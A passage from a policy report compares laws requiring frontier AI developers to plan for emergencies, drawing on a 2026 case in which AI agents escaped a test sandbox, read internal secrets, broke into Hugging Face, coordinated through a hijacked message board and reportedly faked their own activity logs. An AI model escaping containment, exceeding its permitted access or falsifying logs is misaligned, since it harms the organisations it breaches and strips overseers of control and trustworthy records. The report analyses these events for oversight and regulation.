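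OpenAI probably bore a nontrivial share of the harm from its own incident. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in its internal systems. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company, and OpenAI says its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. A company that expects consequences like these has a reason to prepare for an incident.

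However, several of those consequences followed only because the public knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face did not know who had built the intruder until OpenAI came forward. Anthropic's earliest case could hardly have cost the company customers or brought an investigation while nobody knew about it. If victims can trace only half of a developer's incidents to it, the developer can expect to pay for only about half of the damage it would otherwise have to cover. The argument for a compulsory plan is therefore strongest for incidents that are hard to trace, which may include many that agents cause on the open internet.

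### Response time

OpenAI later found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not been running the system on those tests. By July 11, no amount of spending could have recovered that time. Similarly, safeguards kept Hugging Face's responders from using commercial models, and it is hard to start negotiating an exemption in the middle of a breach.

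There is also reason to expect more emergencies, however careful developers become. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems with tightly connected parts, some failures interact in ways nobody can foresee, and people have little time to correct them. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, because they act quickly and companies are adding them to already complex systems. If some accidents are unavoidable, prevention alone can't be enough.

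A developer could accept both premises about response time and prepare voluntarily, so the premises alone don't justify a legal duty. Justifying one also requires a reason why companies won't prepare in time, such as the pressure of competition or the fact that the harm would fall on outsiders.

### Competition

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies acknowledged in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that competitive pressure makes it difficult for any company or country to slow down alone. The letter was about automating AI research, but the same pressure applies to safeguards that use computing power or delay a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the added computing cost of OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development. A rival without such monitoring could spend that money on a better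 model.

Competitive pressure explains why a company might avoid monitoring every test or giving a night-shift engineer the power to stop an expensive training run, but not why it would fail to keep an up-to-date list of emergency contacts. Updating the list takes too little time and money to put a company behind its competitors. The competition argument therefore supports a duty to have the expensive parts of a working response more than a duty to write them down.

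A national law removes the disadvantage only among the companies it covers. If a foreign developer can sell to the same customers without meeting the requirement, domestic companies still bear a cost that it avoids. In their letter, the employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort.

### Early signs

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) observed that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. It also predicted that voluntary information-sharing would fall short as companies had more to lose from transparency. The first signs of the Hugging Face incident are consistent with this. In late May, agents were leaving messages for each other, and only someone with access to OpenAI's internal systems could have seen this.

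But outsiders can see early signs too. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that, in a different incident, outside researchers found 18,000 posts by AI agents that had taken over a German message board to communicate during a task. The agents identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. Outsiders can often see what an agent does once it reaches the internet, but the developer has the records that show where it came from, which other agents were involved and whether they are still running.

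The OpenAI and Anthropic cases also show that having access to warning signs is not enough. OpenAI's staff saw some in May and again in June, when those on call decided the test could continue. Anthropic had records of its models' behaviour in April but did not find the problem until it looked for it months later. A duty based on this argument would have to require developers to examine their records, pass warnings to someone who can act, and accept warnings from outsiders. Requiring only a written description of the monitoring system would not ensure that developers do any of these things.

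### A contact for the authorities

After the July breach, officials had to seek information through slow, formal channels. Members of Congress led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety. Several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Letters and subpoenas can help establish what happened, but officials could not use them to stop an agent still inside someone's servers.

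A named contact would be among the cheapest requirements a law could impose. The contact would need to answer at night, know which models are running and have the authority to stop them. CNAS recommended going further, with regular joint exercises for officials and companies, and input from AI companies into the government's incident response playbooks. People who have practised together have less to explain to each other in a crisis.

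Having a contact at OpenAI would not have solved the problem in the Australian case, because the government could not have called about a breach it did not know had happened. Someone at the company would have had to recognise the breach and know whom to tell. The argument therefore supports a two-way arrangement that obliges the developer to make the first call.

### Objections and replies

**The rules would come too early.** Legislators might write detailed procedures for the emergencies they can imagine and fail to cover the ones that occur. CNAS, which favours preparation, concedes that most early regulatory proposals will inevitably rest more on projections than on robust evidence. OpenAI, for example, describes its 30-minute rule as a short-term measure and eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. A statute that fixed the limit at 30 minutes could soon look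 too lenient or irrelevant.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by specifying what the plan has to achieve. A requirement that someone with authority to stop a model always be reachable would make sense for almost any incident. Waiting is also risky. CNAS points out that safeguards take time to develop, and that a catastrophe could provoke a backlash like the one that set back nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The objection was also stronger in 2025 than it is now, because the 2026 incidents provided evidence of several ordinary weaknesses, including warnings that did not reach the right people and tests that nobody was monitoring.

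**Smaller firms could not afford it.** Preparation has fixed costs, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. The $2 million in the worked example would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 20% for one earning $10 million. eWeek similarly expects monitoring to raise the barrier to entry for building frontier models.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, as California does for its safety frameworks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wants frontier safety requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. This deals with the cost but may become unsafe, because OpenAI itself expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those in the July incident. A small company with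 such a model could do as much damage as a large one. The law could reasonably require that company to have a short plan with a named contact and a tested way to stop the model, even if it exempted the company from the more expensive requirements.

**A compulsory plan would give false reassurance.** The 2026 incidents give this objection considerable support. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. CIO Dive reported that the company was responding to requirements in California's law. The framework's section on critical safety incidents covered detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting, and OpenAI also had an incident response plan. Anyone who checked for documents that spring would have found both, but the early signs still did not get an adequate response.

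The best reply is that the documents did not cause the failure, and abolishing them would not have made anyone escalate the warnings. OpenAI responded by making its plan more specific and changing how staff use it. This suggests a plan can help if it assigns decisions to particular people and the company checks that they can carry them out. It does not justify a duty that only requires a company to produce a document, and other hazardous industries have also had trouble with plans that existed only on paper. A weak duty could make things worse if officials took compliance as a reason to stop asking questions.

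**Companies already have incentives to manage risk, and the courts can deal with what those incentives miss.** Jackson argues that good risk management can be a competitive advantage. Accidents reduce what companies and countries gain from AI, and Jackson describes plausible ones that cost millions to billions of dollars. A company that recovers quickly could therefore overtake one that reached a new capability first. OpenAI's changes after July also show that a company can act without waiting for Congress.

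Jackson's argument works best for costs that fall on the company making the decision. A developer gains no obvious advantage from reducing damage to strangers who will never find out whose agent caused it. In principle, courts could correct this by making the developer pay, but victims would have to identify the developer, and the rules about responsibility would have to be settled. The University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) noted that runaway agents raise new questions about how to attribute liability. In the worked example, the developer would have a financial reason to prepare only if liability raised its share of the expected damage from 10% to at least 50%. The case for a duty would be weaker if courts began to impose that much liability reliably.

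**Governments should require disclosure and leave the methods to companies.** Developers know their own systems better than regulators do, and one company's disclosure can affect other companies too. OpenAI's announcement in July that its models had escaped led Anthropic to investigate, and Meta then found similar cases, all without a regulator prescribing a method. Requiring a particular emergency procedure might have achieved less than the announcement did.

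Disclosure still comes after somebody has noticed the problem, and companies can control how much they reveal and when. Three days after OpenAI identified itself, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that the company had not said when it would release them. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. OpenAI published the full report on August 26. It may have needed those weeks to get the facts right, but during that time other developers were running tests that might have had the same weaknesses. Disclosure and a duty to prepare would serve different purposes, and a law could require both without dictating technical methods.

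### RAND's study of expert opinion

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy which kinds of rules they considered promising. They used the Delphi method, in which the same participants answer questions over several rounds and can reconsider their views after seeing how the group responded. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the panel assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

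The experts considered the desirability and feasibility of most categories of measures uncertain, and by the final round they had become more sceptical about feasibility. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

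These results count against a strict duty. A requirement to publish an emergency plan somewhat resembles the disclosure measures that the panel preferred, but a requirement to meet a government standard and pass an audit looks much more like the measures it ranked lowest. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on the states, industry and nongovernmental groups. California and New York passed laws later in 2025, which fits that expectation.

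However, the panel was small, and it gave its answers about 17 months before the Hugging Face breach. Feasibility also depends partly on politics. An expert in early 2025 had good reason to doubt that AI companies would accept mandatory federal rules, but at least one of the largest has since asked for them. Repeating the study now would be useful, although widely publicized incidents can make people overestimate what a new law would achieve.

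### What OpenAI and its critics now ask for

OpenAI's requests became more specific during 2026. In June it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which proposed a national framework based on existing state laws. Its requirements, as listed in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, included detecting and reporting critical safety incidents, independent assessment and meaningful liability. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, one weakness is that the government evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment.

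By September, Lehane was calling on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said that recent jumps in capability had changed the company's view. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the timing was odd, since the European Union had just agreed to scale back similar rules.

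Lehane's most concrete proposal on emergencies is a duty to notify. A developer would have to give affected parties prompt written notice if its model, during development or testing, got around another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This would plainly cover a case like Hugging Face's. But it would not have shortened the ten-day delay in July much, because OpenAI took only about a day to notify Hugging Face once it had made the connection. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company did not know what its agents were doing. A duty to detect incidents and escalate warnings could have saved far more time than a duty to notify promptly.

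A week after Lehane's article, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to let states add stricter rules. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The letter does not mention emergency plans, so under its proposal whoever wrote the standards would decide whether to require them.

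OpenAI made a further proposal on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published on October 21, asks governments to enact safety and security requirements. It also calls for using lessons from incidents involving agents to strengthen monitoring, security and incident response.

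The October blueprint would also extend security obligations beyond developers to the services that host models, the organisations that offer them to customers, and users, each of which would have to secure the systems it controls. That could help in an emergency, when a developer may need other parties to act but a law that binds only the developer cannot require them to. In the invented incident with the deleted records, one cloud provider took over an hour to act on an emergency call, and a customer had to switch off its own copy.

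## Current laws that require a plan

OpenAI and its critics are arguing over what to add to the few existing laws. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to write safety frameworks that touch on incident response. New York's requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's a year later. South Korea and China have binding rules of a different kind. None of these laws deals specifically with emergency plans for frontier AI. In California, New York and Illinois, the duty to plan for an emergency comes from the same seven-word item in a list of ten.

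### Which developers the laws cover

The three states use identical thresholds, as the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the EU's computing threshold as one-tenth of the states'. The EU sets no minimum revenue.

| Law | Who must prepare | Start date |
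|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | January 1, 2028 (contact details a year earlier) |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
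| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies whose systems reach 10^26 operations and meet further conditions | January 22, 2026 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators of any size | June 1, 2017 |

Only the EU's frontier rules apply to a start-up that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe and the United States. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, the company also becomes a frontier developer under California law. It must then report critical safety incidents to the state, but if its revenue is $100 million, it doesn't have to write a plan for responding to them. That duty begins in the year after its revenue, combined with its affiliates', passes $500 million.

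Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to give enough computing power to meet the law's threshold, so the law can apply before the model is finished. But the company's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it could leave out a dangerous model trained with less computing power. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

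New York's original bill had a second test, which covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState reports that the final version adopted California's definition instead. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

### California's wording

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of ten topics. The statute doesn't define "approaches" or list the parts a response plan must have, so each developer decides whether to mention severity levels, deputies, shutdown procedures or contacts at cloud providers.

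Three invented sentences show how much room this leaves.

| Sentence in the framework | Does it describe an approach? | What the developer has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| "We maintain procedures for critical safety incidents." | Barely, since it says only that procedures exist | Having some procedures |
| "An on-call lead grades each alert and can suspend a model." | Yes | Keeping someone on call who has that authority |
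| "The on-call lead can suspend any model for 24 hours, and we rehearse this twice a year." | Yes, and in some detail | All of the above, plus two rehearsals a year |

A company would violate SB 53 if it published the third sentence and held only one rehearsal. It would be much harder to accuse a company of a violation if it had published the first sentence, even if it never held a rehearsal.

The clause is also narrow, because it concerns critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. In the invented case of the deleted records, nobody had been hurt at 2:10 in the morning, so an engineer whose plan covered only critical safety incidents would have had no instructions. Two other items on the list partly fill this gap. The developer must describe its governance practices for ensuring it carries out the framework, and how it manages catastrophic risk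 from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's agents were in internal tests when they began reaching the internet, so a developer that took the second item seriously would have had to consider that kind of event in its framework.

SB 53 has two other provisions that could help a warning reach the company. A developer must publish a way for the public to contact it by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must also give staff who work on critical safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. They must update the person who made the report every month and tell directors and officers about reports at least once a quarter. These intervals would suit a dispute about safety policy, but they are too long for an agent that has escaped a test environment, which needs attention the same night.

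A developer must publish material changes to its framework within 30 days, review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The statute does not require a review after an incident, a reorganisation or the departure of someone with a role in the response. A company could therefore meet the annual deadline even if its list of people who can shut down a model was ten months out of date.

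California officials still have to decide how much detail to expect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early implementation choices that will shape California's policy for years. The statute gives officials few tools for setting that level. The only regulations it mentions would recognise federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to the state's, and it gives no agency a specific power to inspect a response plan. The state would probably have to raise the standard through guidance, or by having the attorney general sue a developer whose description was too thin.

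### New York's requirement for detail

New York copied California's list but changed the sentence that introduces it. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. Kodama and Chen read this as requiring a more detailed framework than California's law does. The change from "approaches" to "handles" may also matter. A company can describe its approach to incidents in terms of principles, but a description of how it handles them should include what its staff do.

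The first of the three invented sentences would very likely fail this test, and the second might fail it too. But the Act doesn't define "in detail" either, and it has the same 30-day rule for changes and the same requirement of at least one review a year.

New York can tighten the requirement more easily than California can. The Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law and may adopt regulations. The office may consider requiring developers to share "plans and protocols", send it their frameworks, or provide information after a critical safety incident. It could use this power to obtain the internal response plans that companies don't publish. Its authority covers reporting and publication, so a rule requiring companies to hold drills would have a weaker legal basis.

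A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming a first, second and third contact to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. However, the Act doesn't require any of the contacts to be reachable at night or able to stop a model, so a company could name three lawyers who work only office hours.

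The renewal rule is stricter for these contacts than for the response plan itself. The developer probably has to file a new statement if the first contact leaves, but the Act requires no filing if the only engineer who can disable a model leaves, unless the company had already put that information in its statement or framework.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in early July 2026. The act uses California's wording, under which a framework describes how the developer "approaches" incident response, and has the same annual review and 30-day rule. As in New York, developers must name three contacts, but Illinois requires them to renew the statement every year.

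Illinois's main addition is a requirement that developers have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going significantly further than California and New York. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

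The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, which requires it to follow the framework it has written. The value of the audit therefore depends on what that framework contains. If a developer had promised two rehearsals a year, the auditor could ask for records of both. If it had written only that it has procedures, the auditor could confirm that they exist but would have little else to test.

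Regardless of what the company has promised, the audit report must include a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including its designation and "empowerment" of senior staff to carry out the framework. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the person in charge of incident response can suspend a profitable model without permission. In advice to clients, the law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that useful controls could include documented escalation procedures for critical safety incidents. The statute doesn't list such procedures.

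Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models both there and across the country. If so, the strictest wording is likely to matter most. A company that published a vague framework for California and a detailed one for New York would invite readers to ask why the first left so much out.

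*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Zhang and colleagues explain that a presidential order generally can't override these state laws without an act of Congress. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state Act if the state's emergency management agency has designated that standard as equivalent. The standard must include independent audits, so a federal law limited to incident reporting would not qualify.

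### The EU's Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must also track serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act itself doesn't require them to write an emergency response plan.

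The more specific commitments are in the code of practice, which a developer can sign to help show that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and name Meta as a company that declined. They cite Commission guidelines under which non-signatories may have to explain how their measures compare with the code's and may receive more requests for information. The obligations began to apply in August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025) gives August 2026 as the date when the Commission can begin enforcing them, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

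The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists what a framework must contain, including risk thresholds, estimates of when future models will cross them, and the division of responsibility. The list has no separate item for incident response, which appears under other commitments, some of which are more practical than anything in the state laws.

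The first is that signatories must decide who is responsible for "managing the response to serious incidents" and give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing resources. For incident tracking and reporting, the resources must match the severity of the incident and the model's role in it. A company that named an incident lead but gave her no engineers would fall short of these commitments, though it might comply with SB 53.

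One weakness of the code is that a signatory can satisfy the measure by giving ownership of the risk, including incident response, to executives who also run research or products. These executives know the systems best, but they have the strongest reasons to keep a model online. To offset this, the code calls for another executive, who has no such role, to support and monitor the work, but it doesn't give that executive a veto over restarting a model after an incident.

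The code's appendix on security calls for a team to monitor alerts and to handle, respond to and recover from security breaches "in a timely and effective manner". This is the clearest staffing requirement for incident response in either the EU or the three states, but it has limits:

- It covers security breaches, so it may not apply when a model causes harm while working inside its permissions.
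- A signatory may use a different measure if that measure achieves the same objective.
- The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.
- The commitment ends for a given model once the developer publishes its weights, after which the developer has little power to contain an incident anyway.

The update rule is much better suited to emergencies than the American one. A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. These reasons may include serious incidents or near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable. The incident can involve another company's model if the models are similar. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, other signatories with comparable agents would have had good reason under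 this rule to check their own frameworks. In its assessment, a signatory must also look for times when it failed to follow its framework, and it must plan remedies if this could happen again.

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send their unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, which means obtaining the company's own internal approvals. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the framework before a model goes on sale.

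Several of the code's key terms are open to interpretation, including "appropriate" resources and a "timely" response. According to the European Commission, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce could agree on what these terms require during an incident, such as how quickly a security team should be able to revoke a model's access.

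### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closer to imposing a direct duty to be ready. For systems above the computing threshold, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which decides the specific methods. The Act requires companies to have a system that can respond, rather than only describe one, but the public doesn't get to see it.

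China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators since 2017 to draw up emergency plans for network security incidents and to activate them when an incident occurs. Operators of critical information infrastructure must also hold regular drills. A company that runs an online AI service would normally count as a network operator, so it needs a plan for events such as intrusions and viruses. The duty doesn't clearly cover a case where a model helps a customer design a weapon while the company's network is working normally. China's most detailed instructions for AI emergencies are in the TC260 guide, which is voluntary.

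China's rules written for generative AI focus on what happens before release. The Interim Measures of August 2023, as described by Zhang and colleagues, require providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. A national standard from April 2025 turns these goals into tests across 31 categories of risk and calls for mechanisms to respond quickly to emergencies. The standard is recommended, so it is not binding in itself.

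Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also promised in December 2024 to set up mechanisms for managing security vulnerabilities and to take timely remedial action. Zhang and colleagues still consider emergency preparedness in China underdeveloped, because most of the rules concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks, much as California does. Such a law would add little on emergency response unless its incident clause required more than California's does.

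### Testing, approval and staffing

The table compares the laws with the duties on the ladder, from having a plan to testing it, and adds a column for staff.

| Law | Have a plan | Publish it | Follow it | Outside approval | Exercises | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | As one topic in the framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No | No | Describe internal governance |
| New York | As one topic, "in detail" | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No | No | Same, plus three contacts for officials |
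| Illinois | As one topic, from 2028 | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No, but an annual compliance audit | No | Same as New York, and the auditor assesses senior staff's authority |
| EU code, for signatories | Through duties on responsibility and security | Summary only, where necessary | Yes | No, but the AI Office receives the full framework | No | People and resources for incident response; a security team |
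| South Korea | As a system for responding to incidents | No | Yes | No, but the ministry receives results | Not in the Act | Not in the Act |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | For network security incidents | No | Must activate it in an incident | No | Critical infrastructure operators only | A person responsible for network security |

The three states require a developer to follow its own plan but go no further. The EU code is weaker on publication and stronger on staffing, so neither approach is clearly stricter overall. A developer that operates in both places must publish its approach for California and assign people and resources for the EU.

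None of the rules written for frontier AI requires a company to rehearse its emergency response. The EU code comes closest because it calls for frequent red-teaming, in which a group attacks the company's systems with its permission. If the security team isn't warned, the exercise can also show whether the team notices the attack and how quickly it acts. But the code's stated purpose for red-teaming is to find security gaps and check who has access. A signatory could run several of these attacks a year without practising how to take a model offline or contact a victim.

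These laws also don't require a regulator to approve the plan. An Illinois auditor can describe a deviation and recommend improvements, but can't stop the developer from using a poor plan. The AI Office can read a signatory's full framework, ask questions, and use its enforcement powers if the company breaches the Act. That gives it more influence than any American state agency, but a company may still put its model on sale before the AI Office has judged whether the response arrangements would work.

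### What developers have published

A single document can cover the requirements of both California and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for one, and it marks which passages come from the EU code, which come from SB 53 and which come from neither. Its heading for "Serious incident response readiness" is grouped with the sections on responsibility, resources and risk culture, which makes sense because a response depends on having people with the authority and means to act. METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company that copied it shouldn't treat the result as a finished plan.

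Some companies' own documents are further along than others. Anthropic's earlier promise that it "will develop" incident procedures would be a poor fit for SB 53 because it states an intention without a deadline, so it would be difficult to prove that the company had broken it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a better outline of a response, since it covers the stages from detection to external reporting. But the company's most specific known rules, such as the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alert, are in its separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

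This division is practical because a company needs to revise its operating instructions quickly and keep some of them secret. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, so a rule in a separate internal plan is enforceable under that duty only if the framework incorporates it. If OpenAI extended the 30 minutes to three hours, it would have to publish and justify the change only if that change materially modified the framework.

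## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Requiring developers to report incidents can show officials how an internal emergency plan performed, even though they may never see the plan. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's reporting requirement began in January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027. Illinois's begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

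The United States has no general federal equivalent, as Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Under older rules, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules may not cover an agent that escapes from a test without causing either kind of incident.

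### How a report works

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an authority appropriate to the emergency, such as the police.

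The report can be short. The statute, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review the report, and either Cal OES or the attorney general may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The public can't get the report through a records request.

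Developers file reports through an online portal on the page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can use the portal too, which is sensible because outsiders may notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did when it noticed its intruder before OpenAI. However, Cal OES is not required to read reports from the public.

New York and Illinois ask for the same four items but start the reporting period earlier. New York's governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours and added incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final amendment kept the 72-hour deadline. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough facts to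 support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the description of the bill in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

This difference in wording could matter more than the difference in days. California's statute doesn't define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it finishes investigating. In the other two states, an engineer's well-founded suspicion would be enough to start the reporting period.

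The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines for them that depend on the harm. Zhang and colleagues give the two shortest deadlines.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority |
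| New York | An incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority |
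| EU code | A serious incident involving the developer's model | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### An invented incident under all four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer is testing an update to a frontier model that it already sells in Europe and the United States. On Monday, March 6, 2028, an agent running on the model escapes the test environment, breaks into a European hospital's prescribing system and changes some of the doses. Two patients receive the wrong dose and fall seriously ill. That evening the hospital disconnects the system and corrects the doses from paper records.

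At 10:00 on Tuesday the hospital publishes the internet addresses the intruder used, and one of the developer's engineers finds them in the company's logs. She now has good reason to think the agent was responsible. Investigators confirm it at 16:00 on Thursday.

| Rules | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Tuesday, March 7, 10:00 | Friday, March 10, 10:00 |
| EU code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Tuesday, March 7, counting from the engineer's find | Sunday, March 12 |
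| California | Thursday, March 9, if discovery means confirmation | Friday, March 24 |

If the damage to the hospital's systems were serious and irreversible, the EU report would be due on Thursday. If the engineer found on Tuesday that the agent was still changing doses, Illinois would require a warning by 10:00 on Wednesday. California would also require one within 24 hours, but a developer that insisted on waiting for confirmation could claim to have until Friday afternoon, when the warning would be of little use to the hospital.

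If a pharmacist instead spotted the altered doses before any patient received them, the agent's actions would be the same, but no state report would be due unless the developer concluded that the agent had deceived it in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The EU deadline would still apply, at least on the European Commission's reading of the Act. Under the state laws, whether officials learn of the break-in can therefore depend on whether someone outside the company notices the altered doses in time.

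### The Hugging Face case under the state definition

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part of the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which the break-in caused, so only the category for deception could apply.

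An incident falls into this category only if a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July whether this had happened, because the agents might simply have used every available means of solving their task without trying to hide it. The evidence is stronger now because, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR's later investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

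The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena read this exclusion as applying to tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Their reading is closer to the text than that of KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

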